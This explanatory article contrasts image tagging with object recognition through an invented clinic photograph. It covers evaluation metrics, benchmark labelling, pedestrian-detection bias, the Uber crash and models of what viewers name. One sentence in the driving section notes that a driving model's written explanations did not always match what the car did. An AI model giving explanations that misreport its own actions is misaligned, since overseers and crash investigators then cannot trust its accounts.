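# Image tagging and object recognition: salience, completeness, and how tags affect the way people see social groups

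## What image tagging and object recognition each produce

Image tagging and object recognition are two tasks in computer vision, the field that builds software to extract information from pictures and video. From a photograph of a beach, a tagging system might return "beach", "sunset" and "swimming", while an object recognition system might return three people, two towels and a dog, and the location of each in the picture. Photo galleries and search engines use tags to find pictures, and cars that brake for pedestrians depend on object recognition. Some commercial services return both kinds of output from a single request, so definitions are needed to distinguish them.

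*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines image tagging as applying tags to an image "so as to describe salient aspects of its contents". Something is salient if it stands out as worth noticing or mentioning. The paper describes the goal of object recognition as identifying every object in the image.

Katzman and colleagues draw three contrasts between image tagging and object recognition. Object recognition covers only objects, whereas tagging also covers actions, facial expressions and the social groups of the people shown. Object recognition aims at completeness, so it should miss nothing, while tagging aims at salience. The outputs also tend to have different users. People read tags or search with them, and tagging systems write alt text (the image description that a screen reader speaks aloud to blind and low-vision users) and sort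 photo collections. Software acts on recognised objects, as when a semi-autonomous car steers around an obstacle without first telling the driver. Katzman and colleagues present this third contrast only as a tendency, and there are exceptions, since a shop manager may well read a detector's count of the tins on a shelf.

Not every definition of tagging includes salience. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, describe tagging as giving an image "all its relevant labels", which sounds much closer to completeness.

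Three related tasks are image classification, which assigns a whole image to a category such as "X-ray" or "landscape"; captioning, which writes a sentence about the image; and segmentation, which marks the exact pixels that belong to each object or region. Usage varies, and MIT's textbook chapter *Object Recognition* treats classification, localization and segmentation as tasks under that heading. A detector identifies every object and marks its position.

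### One photograph, two outputs

Suppose a photograph taken in a clinic shows a woman doctor in a headscarf, a man in a wheelchair and a third person. It also shows the wheelchair itself, a stethoscope, a desk, a laptop, two cups, a chair, a lamp, a plant, a clock and a poster. The photograph and the scores below are invented. The photograph is 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high. Each box gives the distance of the object's top left corner from the left and top edges, then the object's width and height.

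| Detector: name | Box (left, top, width, height) | Confidence | Tagger: tag | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 280, 190, 210, 520 | 0.98 | clinic | 0.92 |
| person | 640, 260, 230, 450 | 0.95 | wheelchair | 0.90 |
| person | 950, 140, 150, 580 | 0.93 | doctor | 0.84 |
| wheelchair | 610, 400, 300, 350 | 0.94 | talking | 0.71 |
| stethoscope | 340, 330, 80, 150 | 0.58 | | |
| desk | 5, 470, 430, 280 | 0.88 | | |
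| laptop | 115, 365, 125, 110 | 0.91 | | |
| cup | 80, 430, 28, 42 | 0.62 | | |
| cup | 248, 430, 28, 42 | 0.41 | | |
| chair | 290, 480, 200, 270 | 0.72 | | |
| lamp | 10, 250, 60, 220 | 0.66 | | |
| plant | 1110, 520, 80, 210 | 0.83 | | |
| clock | 560, 60, 80, 80 | 0.79 | | |
| poster | 740, 40, 170, 200 | 0.52 | | |

The detector returns 14 boxes in 11 categories, while the tagger returns four words. The tags don't include counts or positions, so "wheelchair" could refer to one wheelchair or six.

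Yet the tags carry information that the boxes lack. "Clinic" names a setting and "talking" names an action, and nobody can draw a sensible box around either. "Doctor" names a role, while the detector labels all three people only as "person". A program could guess more about them from the positions of the boxes, since the stethoscope's box lies inside the first person's box and the wheelchair's box overlaps the second's.

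The headscarf appears in neither column because neither system has "headscarf" in its category list, the set of names it can apply. The detector has still met its goal of completeness, which only requires finding every object that belongs to a category on its list, so it would get a perfect score on a test that used the same list.

Real services return similar output. In Microsoft's developer documentation page *Object detection*, the sample output for a picture of someone at a computer has four entries, each with a box: a person (0.855), a laptop (0.85), a computer keyboard (0.51) and a "kitchen appliance" (0.501). According to the same page, only the tagging function can return a term like "indoor", which has no location. The sample in Microsoft's *Image tagging (version 4.0)* is a list of 23 words for a picture of a house, from "grass" to "landscaping", with no boxes. Google Cloud gives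 five labels for a picture of a street, including "night" and "snapshot".

Some products combine tagging and object recognition. According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference page for Amazon's image service, one request returns labels for objects, events and concepts, along with boxes around common objects. A single tulip can be labeled "flower", "plant" and "tulip". So the distinction between the two tasks is about what the output is for, and it doesn't always match how companies package their software.

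### From pixels to tags

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the usual format, each number ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three such numbers at every point, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*).

A model turns this grid into one score per category. The simplest version, which Farhadi and Pratt (2025) set out in a university lecture, takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 3,072 numbers. To score one category, the model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For ten categories it does this ten times, with different weights each time. The whole model is *f*(*x*, *W*) = *Wx* + *b*, where *x* is the image, *W* the table of weights and *b* the constants. Modern models stack many such steps with simple non-linear operations in between, which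 lets them respond to edges, textures and shapes instead of single pixels.

The weights come from training. People first label a set of images, and those labels are the ground truth, the answers treated as correct. The training program then adjusts the weights a little at a time until the scores fit the labels.

A raw score *s* can be any number, so the model usually converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. The result is the confidence, which Microsoft describes as an estimate of how likely a tag is. Because it estimates only whether the tag is correct, an unimportant tag can have high confidence.

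Tagging needs this calculation separately for every category, because several tags can be true at once. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an open textbook, gives the example of a picture of the Town Musicians of Bremen, the donkey, dog, cat and rooster of the German fairy tale. A classifier that must choose one animal will get the picture wrong whichever it chooses. The textbook calls the alternative multi-label classification, in which the model scores each label separately and a high score for one doesn't lower the others.

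Finally, the developer picks a confidence threshold, and the system returns every tag at or above it. Amazon's default is 55%. In the clinic photograph, a threshold of 0.75 would remove "talking" and leave the other three tags.

The category list may hold a handful of names or thousands. In *Recognize Anything*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a tagging model with 6,449 tags for objects, scenes, attributes and actions. They used a parser to extract tags from 14 million sentences that accompanied images, then chose by hand from the 10,000 most frequent. The model also converts each tag's name into numbers and compares these with the numbers it computes from the image. Users can therefore add a tag that was not in the training, such as "headscarf", though accuracy on such tags was lower in the researchers' tests.

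### Adding a box for each object

An older method of detection, which Birchfield teaches first, reuses a classifier. The program scores a small window of the image, then moves the window slightly and scores again until it has covered the whole image. It repeats this on enlarged and shrunken copies of the image to find objects of other sizes. Windows that score above the threshold become detections. Several overlapping windows usually score above the threshold for the same cup, so a last step merges the duplicates. Later detectors compute the four numbers that define each box directly, in the same way that they compute scores.

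*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent design from Meta. The user types a short noun phrase, and the model returns the outline and box of every matching object. The model has to determine whether the object is in the image, for which the whole scene is useful evidence, and exactly where it is, which depends on local detail. Carion and colleagues found that a model does better when separate parts handle these two tasks. One part produces a single presence score for the phrase. Another gives each candidate location a score on the assumption that the object is present. The final confidence is the product of the two scores. If "cup" had a presence score of 0.90 in the clinic photograph, and the two cups had location scores of 0.69 and 0.46, the final figures would be the 0.62 and 0.41 in the table.

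With such a model, the user types the list of categories. The model looks for a headscarf only if the user thinks to type "headscarf", so what the list leaves out now depends on the user rather than the developer.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a system does against the ground truth. A correct output is a true positive, a wrong one is a false positive, and something the system should have returned but didn't is a false negative. Google gives the standard formulas in its guidance for developers:

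precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of a system's outputs that are correct. Recall is the share of what is in the image that the system found, so it is the natural measure of completeness.

The detector's table assumes a threshold of 0.30. All 14 boxes are right and nothing on the list is missing, so precision and recall are both 100%. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.60, the stethoscope, the poster and one cup disappear. Precision stays at 100%, but recall falls to 11 out of 14, or 79%. If the developer lowers it to 0.20 instead, suppose that two wrong candidates get through, a waste bin labelled "cup" and a door handle labelled "clock". Recall is then 100% and precision is 14 out of 16, or 88%. In real photographs, a single threshold rarely gets everything right, because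 the scores of right and wrong candidates overlap. Small objects are especially hard to detect. According to Microsoft's documentation, its detector usually misses anything that takes up less than 5% of the image, and eight of the 14 objects in the clinic photograph are below that size.

Whether to prioritize precision or recall depends on the use. Microsoft suggests high precision for a photo-sharing app, where wrong tags make search results worse, and high recall for insurance claims, where a missed detail could matter and a human reviewer can remove mistakes.

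Measuring a tagger's recall also requires someone to decide which tags the image should have. The clinic tagger's recall is only 9% against the detector's 11 categories, because it named the wheelchair and left out the other ten. But a system that describes salient things should leave out the lamp. Recall is a fair test of tagging only if the ground truth is a list of what is salient.

Published tests usually count every listed category that is present instead. Zhang and colleagues compared their tagger with a detector called Grounding DINO this way, ignoring the boxes. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with a list of 80 object categories, both had about 83% precision, but the detector was more complete, with 87% recall against the tagger's 66%. On ADE20k, a collection with 150 categories, the tagger did better on both measures, with 53% precision and 50% recall against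 the detector's 34% and 25%.

General-purpose AI models that accept images and answer in text now do both image tagging and object recognition, and the wording of the request affects their results much as a threshold would. Xie and colleagues had a version of Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, tag photographs from COCO. When they showed it the candidate categories and asked which were present, precision was 66% and recall 95%. When they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each category, precision rose to 76% and recall fell to 92%, but the computing time was roughly fourteen times as long.

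Drawing boxes was harder for these models. *LMM-Det* (2025) reported that they tended to propose too few, which hurt their results. *DetPO* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, with optimised prompts, achieved higher average precision (a score that combines precision and recall) than specialist detectors across 20 datasets. Microsoft will shut down its separate image analysis service in September 2028 and recommends OpenAI's GPT models among the replacements.

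### Why the difference might matter morally

Katzman and colleagues think that tagging raises a moral question of its own because tags describe only some of what is in a picture. On their view, the tags convey what and who in the picture is important and how they deserve to be described, and people who read them may come to see the world accordingly. A tagger could return "doctor", "nurse" or "woman" for the clinic photograph, or only "wheelchair", with no word for the man sitting in it. Each choice gives a reader who can't see the picture a different account of the people in the room. A detector's three "person" boxes also involve choices, but if they go straight to a braking system, nobody forms an impression from them. The worry is representational harm, which is harm to the standing of a whole social group through the way it is portrayed, as opposed to allocational harm, which is the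 unfair denial of things like jobs, loans or housing.

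## Detecting every object, and why automated driving needs it

Whether a detector has found every object depends on its category list, as with the headscarf in the clinic photograph. It also depends on whether parts of things count as objects, and on the smallest object size included in the test.

### What counts as an object

The 80 categories for the COCO photographs include person, laptop, cup, chair, potted plant and clock, but not wheelchair, stethoscope, desk, lamp or poster. Only nine of the 14 objects in the clinic photograph would therefore count, and a detector's score would not drop if it missed the wheelchair.

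Whether a wheel counts as an object depends on the dataset. COCO has no category for wheels, but the annotator of ADE20k labelled parts as well as whole objects. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) reports that ADE20k has about 3,000 names for objects, parts and background regions. If parts are included, the wheelchair becomes a frame, a seat and several wheels, and the correct count for the photograph is no longer 14.

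Even with a settled list, people disagree about where an object ends. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018), in *The Open Images Dataset V4*, had to decide whether a camera includes its straps and whether a fountain includes its water. In some parts of the world, annotators took "human hand" to mean the whole arm. The researchers drew two example boxes for each of 600 categories and showed them to annotators before every session. Carion and colleagues, whose SAM 3 model accepts any short noun phrase, faced the same question with mirrors, which may or may not include the frame. For part of their test, they asked three experts to label each phrase and compared the model's output with whichever expert's answer it matched best.

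*Unidentified Video Objects* (2021) drops category names and requires a system to outline every object. Its videos contain about 12 objects on average and nearly 100 in extreme cases. Without a category list, someone still has to decide whether a part, such as a wheel, counts as a separate object.

Tests also leave out small objects, often because people can't label them reliably. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, ignored every pedestrian whose box covered fewer than 10,000 pixels because annotators disagreed too much about the smaller ones. The same cutoff would remove both cups and the clock from the clinic photograph. But on a road, a small box usually means a distant person, and a fast car needs to detect people while they are still far away.

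### Labels that nobody checked

COCO's annotators looked for all 80 categories in every image, but this approach doesn't scale to much larger collections. Gupta and colleagues planned a later collection, LVIS, with 164,000 images and more than 1,000 categories. Checking every image for every category would have required over 164 million yes-or-no judgments, many of them about borderline cases.

Gupta and colleagues instead built LVIS as a union of small datasets, one per category. For "lamp", annotators marked the lamps in one set of images and confirmed that another set has none. The scoring program scores lamp detections only on those images. Developers don't learn which images those are, so their detectors have to look for every category in every image. Because people make up 30% of the labelled objects in COCO, the team also limited each category's marked images to 1% of the collection.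 As a result, many LVIS images contain unlabelled people.

For Open Images, Google's collection of 9.2 million images, a classifier proposes labels and people confirm or reject them. Any label that nobody verified counts as unknown. For the test images, the classifier proposed only labels with a confidence above 0.5, so an object it missed tends to stay unknown. Finding that object neither raises nor lowers a better detector's score.

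| Collection | Categories with boxes or outlines | What people checked | What happens to a correct detection that has no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 80 | Every category in every image | Counts as a false positive |
| LVIS | More than 1,000 | Each category in a subset of images | Ignored if nobody checked that category in the image |
| Open Images | 600 | Labels that a classifier proposed | Unknown if nobody verified the label |

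Salience also affects which objects these collections include. LVIS annotators visit an image repeatedly, each marking an object of a new category, until three of them find nothing more to add. Gupta and colleagues observe that annotators mark obvious and salient objects first and incidental ones later. The researchers then kept only the categories that turned up in two separate runs. So an object that few people notice is less likely to enter the ground truth, even though the collection is meant to test completeness.

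### How a detector gets its score

The scoring program must first decide whether a box is in the right place. It compares the detector's box with the annotator's:

overlap = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

If the detector puts the box for the first cup 6 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 22 × 42 = 924 square pixels and the combined area is 1,428, so the overlap is 0.65. The same 6-pixel error on the desk, which is 430 pixels wide, gives an overlap of 0.97. Small objects therefore need much more exact boxes to reach the same overlap.

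The older rule requires an overlap of 0.5, so the cup counts as found. BDD100K, a large collection of driving footage, requires 0.75, so the box is a false positive and the cup is a false negative. Each real object can match only one box, so a second box on the same cup is also a false positive.

Suppose a detector returns 13 boxes for the clinic photograph. It misses a cup and the poster, and it labels a waste bin "cup". Twelve boxes are right, so precision is 12/13, or 92%, and recall is 12/14, or 86%. If the annotators forgot the plant, which the detector found, the ground truth has only 13 objects, and COCO's rules count the plant's box as a mistake. Precision and recall both fall to 11/13, or 85%, though the detector's output is the same. Under LVIS's rules, if nobody had checked the image for plants, the scoring program would ignore the plant's box and precision would be 11/12, or 92%.

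Names can cause similar unfairness. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a toy deer that annotators labelled only as "toy". A detector that returns "deer" is correct but still loses points. *Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026) applies the rule strictly, so even a synonym such as "television" counts as a false positive if the category list uses another word. LVIS avoids the problem with synonyms by grouping them into one category.

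Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold, so researchers usually report average precision, which summarizes them across all thresholds. They compute it separately for each category, over the whole test set. For example, if three photographs of the clinic contain four cups in total and the detector returns five boxes for "cup", the program sorts the boxes by confidence and recalculates precision and recall after each one.

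| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | yes | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.62 | yes | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.55 | no | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.41 | yes | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 0.20 | no | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |

Each correct box raises recall by 0.25. Average precision is the sum of these increases, each multiplied by the precision at that point: 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth cup, which the detector never found, adds nothing. (Scoring programs also smooth the curve slightly.) Papers report the average over all categories, usually multiplied by 100. For COCO, they also average over ten overlap rules, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The strictest rules require more overlap than the 0.88 that Kuznetsova and colleagues cite between the boxes of human experts.

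Average precision depends only on the order of the confidence scores, which is another drawback for anyone building a system with the detector. If every confidence in the table were a tenth as high, average precision would still be 0.69, but a program that acted only on boxes with confidence above 0.5 would find no cups. Carion and colleagues raise this problem, and in their test they count only predictions with confidence above 0.5.

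### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 Carion and colleagues reported average precision of 56.4 on COCO and 53.6 on LVIS for SAM 3, which had not been trained on either dataset. They also built a harder test with 207,000 different phrases, including many for things that aren't in the picture. On the part that three people had labelled, SAM 3 scored 55.7 for its boxes and Gemini 2.5 scored 14.4. People scored only 74.0, presumably because they disagree about what some phrases cover.

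General-purpose models have since improved a great deal. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with specialist detectors and with its own model. It uses the F1 score, averaged over overlap rules. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

| Model | COCO | LVIS | Crowded scenes (Dense200) | Tiny objects (VisDrone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, a specialist detector | 60.6 | 52.6 | 24.9 | 34.5 |
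| Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general model | 46.5 | 49.9 | 14.0 | 31.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.8 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 37.1 |
| GroundAnything-VLM | 63.7 | 56.6 | 75.6 | 40.7 |

GPT-6 Astra scores slightly higher than the specialist detector on everyday photographs and much higher on crowded scenes. Tiny objects remain difficult for all the models compared, and none reached 43 on VisDrone, a dataset of images taken from drones.

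Part of the difficulty is that general models divide a picture into patches and turn the patches into tokens, the units they compute with. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) measured how large a target had to be for a model to find it half the time. The target had to be about 1.3 tokens across for Gemini 2.5, 0.54 for Qwen3-VL and 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were all below 0.3, but they rest on extrapolation because these models still did well on nearly the smallest targets tested. A finer patch grid doesn't explain the progress, since Gemini 3.8's recall was 58 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5's with the same grid and the same images.

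Detectors that accept typed words can also miss objects because of the wording. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested four detectors with phrases that meant the same thing, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles". On COCO images, Grounding DINO's average precision (at the 0.5 overlap rule) was 83.8 with the best wording for each category and 60.4 with the worst. For OWLv2, the difference was only about five points. In one picture of a food truck, OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person for "person" and for "human", but its confidence was 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human", so a threshold of 0.10 would remove the box only when the prompt was "human".

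*VL-SAM-V3* (2026) distinguishes detection with supplied category names from open-ended detection, in which the model must generate the names itself. Only open-ended detection comes close to finding every object in the everyday sense.

A model with a high average score can also be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each (16 right answers) averaged 86%.

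An AI judge that sorted the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to misperceiving the picture. Wrong positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting made up 23%. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of the cases in which a model failed a question. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its reliability by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only three on visual ones. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the error rates would be lower in ordinary use. Still, counting partly hidden objects is close to what a detector does on a busy street.

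### From a detection to the brake

Automated driving systems have traditionally worked in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the scene. A detector marks the objects, and a tracker links the detections from one moment to the next to work out each object's speed and direction. A prediction program estimates where each object will go. A planner chooses a path and speed for the car, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

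In such a system, the planner can't brake for an object that no earlier stage has detected, and a late detection leaves the car less room to stop. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres per second and needs about 14 metres to stop if it slows by 7 metres per second every second. Detecting the object half a second late adds another 7 metres.

Missing an object in one frame seldom matters, because the camera soon takes another. But misses in consecutive frames aren't independent, because a parked van that hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide her in the next, and poor light affects every frame. If misses were independent, a detector that missed her in one frame out of ten would miss her in three consecutive frames only once in a thousand times.

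A car can also only use models that are fast enough. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds to process an image with more than 100 objects on a powerful data-centre chip. GroundAnything, from the car maker XPeng and several universities, outputs its boxes as a series of tokens, about 46 for a COCO image and 447 for a crowded one. At the fastest rate that Yu and colleagues report, 3.73 milliseconds per token, the crowded image would take about 1.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres.

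An automated driving system can detect a person and still fail to brake. This happened on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the events in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

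The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. It classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and alternated between the two before settling on a bicycle. It never identified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the category changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also treated any object classified as "other" as stationary. So although it kept detecting her, it didn't recognize that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. The system also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

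The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was in control. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and braked only after the impact. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

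Detecting every object was therefore necessary but far from sufficient. The system also had to categorize objects correctly, because its predictions depended on the category. With the one-second delay, Uber chose precision over recall at the last stage, accepting a higher risk of failing to brake for a person in order to reduce the risk of braking unnecessarily.

### Whether detectors miss some pedestrians more often

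Wilson and colleagues asked in 2019 whether detectors work equally well for pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. They took images from BDD100K and sorted the pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how easily skin burns. Types 1 to 3 are generally lighter and types 4 to 6 darker. The test images contained 387 people in the lighter group and 100 in the darker group. The researchers then ran eight detectors trained on COCO.

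| Overlap rule | Average precision, lighter skin | Average precision, darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 |

The detectors found people in both groups about equally well (first row), but their boxes fitted people with darker skin less closely. This suggests that the 11-point gap in the second row is a difference in how well the boxes fit rather than in who gets detected. A badly fitting box can still do harm, for example if the software uses it to judge how far away someone is.

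Labelling conventions may account for some of the gap. A person's box in BDD100K often includes an umbrella or suitcase, whereas COCO's boxes generally don't. When Wilson and colleagues trained one of the detectors on BDD100K, the gap under the stricter rule shrank from 9.5 points to 6.3, but almost entirely because the score for lighter-skinned people fell. Leaving out partly hidden people didn't close the gap. At night, the detector did better on darker-skinned pedestrians, but there were only 15 of them.

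As a remedy, the researchers tripled the weight that training gave to errors on darker-skinned pedestrians. The score for that group rose from 53.5 to 58.3, and the score for lighter-skinned pedestrians rose from 59.8 to 63.4.

The small sample is the study's main weakness. Wilson and colleagues calculated that an estimate from 100 people could be off by 17 points in either direction. They would have needed about 4,000 people in the darker group and 12,000 in the lighter one to confirm a true gap of five points. They argue that the pattern is unlikely to be entirely spurious because it recurred across models and training runs, but most of those tests used the same few hundred people.

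In a broader test, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images with 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone. The clearest result was that the detectors' miss rate was about 20% higher for children than for adults. The study also found significant gender differences at night. A 2023 version of the paper highlighted a 7.5% difference between light-skinned and dark-skinned people, but the summary of the published version doesn't mention it. The evidence for a disadvantage is thus stronger for children than for people with darker skin. Part of the age gap is probably due to size, since a child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance.

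Both studies tested detectors on recorded images, not whole cars on the road. A car that also has radar and lidar might do better, and one that reacts slowly might do worse. But if a real system brakes later for children, the harm is physical injury, which can happen without anyone reading the label "person" or thinking less of children. Better sensors, more varied training images or a lower speed would help, but a more respectful category name would not.

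### Ranking objects and writing about them

Driving software doesn't treat all its detections alike, which complicates the contrast between completeness and salience. A busy street may contain more road users than a car's computer can analyse fully in the time available. *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (Refaat, Ding et al., 2019) describes a system that ranks road users and gives the most important ones the most computing time. Its training data came from running the planner in simulation on recorded drives, where it had time to analyse every road user, and logging which ones caused it to act.

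Philion, Kar and Fidler applied a similar idea to scoring in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They run a planner once on the detector's output and once on the ground truth, then measure how much the two plans differ. Plain recall counts every missed object equally, but this metric gives more weight to misses that change the plan more. Missing a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb can change the plan completely, while missing a parked car far behind may not change it at all.

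So driving does involve judging which objects matter, but unlike in tagging, the answer depends on where the car is going and how fast. A man in a bright costume on the pavement may be the first thing a viewer would name, yet the planner can safely give him low priority. Grey debris in the lane is easy to overlook and could cause a crash. Because the system has to detect an object before it can judge it irrelevant, the detector should still aim to find every object, even if the planner soon filters out most of them.

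Some recent driving models are a harder case because they list which objects matter. Waymo's EMMA (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes in camera images and produces the car's planned path as text. Before the path, it can describe the scene, list the critical objects with their coordinates, describe what they are doing and state a decision. In the researchers' tests, this reasoning improved planning by 6.7% over a version that produced only the path. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) produces an explanation linking its decision to a cause on the road, and the company reported up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult situations.

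A list of critical objects is much like a set of tags. It names a few important objects in words a person can read. In normal driving, no person needs to read them. The model uses the words as an intermediate step, and they are useful if they improve the car's path. The choice of words matters in another way if the text also appears on a passenger's screen or in a crash investigator's file, because "pedestrian" and "jaywalker" suggest different ideas about who was at fault. A reader would also need to know whether the explanation matches what the car did. Nvidia used additional training to bring the two closer together, so they evidently did not always match before.

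## What makes something in an image worth mentioning

Driving software can judge how much an object matters by whether it would change the car's path. Since a tagger doesn't plan a path, it should instead return what is salient, and an object can be salient in at least four senses.

Something in an image may be worth mentioning because it draws the eye, as the poster in the clinic photograph would if it were bright red on a white wall. It may be something viewers name when asked what the picture shows, as most would surely name the people. A particular reader may need to know about it, as someone choosing lamps for a waiting room would need to know about the lamp. Whether it seems notable may also depend on culture. People in one country might mention the doctor's headscarf, while people in another might find it unremarkable.

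### Looking, naming and saliency maps

*Human Attention in Image Captioning* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) compared where people look in a photograph with what they say about it. Five native English speakers each described 1,000 photographs aloud, in one sentence per photograph, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They looked at 96% of the objects they described, but described only 44% of the objects they looked at. On average, they looked at the objects they described for 1.68 seconds and at the others for 0.52 seconds.

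People tend to look at high-contrast areas of an image, but perhaps only because the objects that matter in a scene often have high contrast, as 't Hart, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) point out in *Fixations on objects in natural scenes*. What viewers are trying to do also affects where they look. In *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, viewers looked more often at objects that were critical to understanding a scene than at the objects that gaze-prediction models ranked highest. When asked to search for a particular object, they looked at that object most.

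Computer vision researchers also use the term "saliency map" for two different things. Some maps predict where people will look. Others help explain a model by highlighting the pixels that most affected one of its scores. These explanatory maps don't measure salience in any of the four senses, which all concern people. A program might calculate, for instance, how much the score for "wheelchair" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If the map highlights the floor, the model may have learned to associate wheelchairs with hospital floors, which a developer would want to know. But people looking at the photograph might not notice the floor, mention it or need to know about it.

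The parts of an image that a captioning model weights most heavily can differ a lot from the parts people look at. Some models give each part of the image a weight as they generate each word, and researchers have presented maps of these weights as imitations of human attention. He and colleagues compared such maps with their own recordings of people's gaze and found that they differed in both place and timing. How closely the maps matched human gaze also had little to do with the quality of the captions.

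### The urn model of what people name

*Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others* (Spain and Perona, 2008) defines an object's importance in an image as the probability that a viewer will mention it first.

The researchers wanted photographs that nobody had taken or chosen with the experiment in mind, so they used 97 pictures by the photographer Stephen Shore, who kept a visual diary of his travels in North America in the 1970s and 1980s. For each photograph, 25 English speakers in the United States each named 10 objects they saw. After the researchers merged synonyms and plurals, two people's lists for the same photograph typically overlapped by only about two thirds, and the order varied widely. Viewers named dozens of different objects for each photograph, most of which only a few people mentioned.

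The table below gives invented importances for the 11 categories in the clinic photograph. The last column shows how many of 25 viewers would name each one first, on average.

| Category | Importance | Expected first mentions |
|---|---|---|
| person | 0.40 | 10 |
| wheelchair | 0.20 | 5 |
| stethoscope | 0.15 | 3.75 |
| desk | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| laptop | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| poster | 0.04 | 1 |
| chair | 0.03 | 0.75 |
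| plant | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| lamp | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| cup | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| clock | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Counting first mentions would work badly for the least important objects. There is a 60% chance that none of the 25 viewers would name a cup first, which would put the cup's importance at zero. Measuring its importance this way would take hundreds of viewers.

Spain and Perona therefore use the whole of each list. They treat the objects as balls in an urn, with bigger balls for more important objects, so that a viewer is more likely to draw them. Once a viewer has named an object, its ball stays out of the urn, and the next draw is from the balls that remain:

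probability that the next object is *w* = importance of *w* / (1 − total importance of the objects already named)

In the clinic photograph, the probability of naming a person first and the wheelchair second is 0.40 × 0.20/0.60 = 0.13. For the wheelchair first and a person second, it is 0.20 × 0.40/0.80 = 0.10. The probability of a full list is the product of ten such factors. A program then searches for the importances that make all 25 lists together most probable. A cup that several viewers name in seventh place now gets an importance above zero, even if nobody names it first.

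The model failed on many photographs with one strong central object. Between 10% and 30% of viewers left that object out, although those who named it did so early. Spain and Perona think some people did not write it down because it was so obvious.

The urn model can't easily explain such lists. A viewer who names ten of the 11 categories in the clinic photograph and leaves out the people must name everything else, including the clock. In the model, the clock comes before a person in only 0.01/0.41, or about 2%, of lists. If a fifth of viewers left out the people, the program would have to assign the people a low importance.

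The researchers' solution is the "forgetful" urn, in which a viewer may draw the first ball and throw it away without naming it. The program can't observe this, so it assumes that the discarded ball was the most important object missing from the viewer's list:

probability that the next object is *w* = importance of *w* / (1 − total importance of the objects already named − highest importance of any object that the viewer never names)

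If a viewer leaves out the people and begins with the wheelchair, the correction raises the probability of the first step from 0.20 to 0.20/(1 − 0.40) = 0.33. This makes the list more probable, so the program no longer has to reduce the importance of the people to fit the list. If a viewer leaves out only the clock, the correction subtracts just 0.01 and changes almost nothing.

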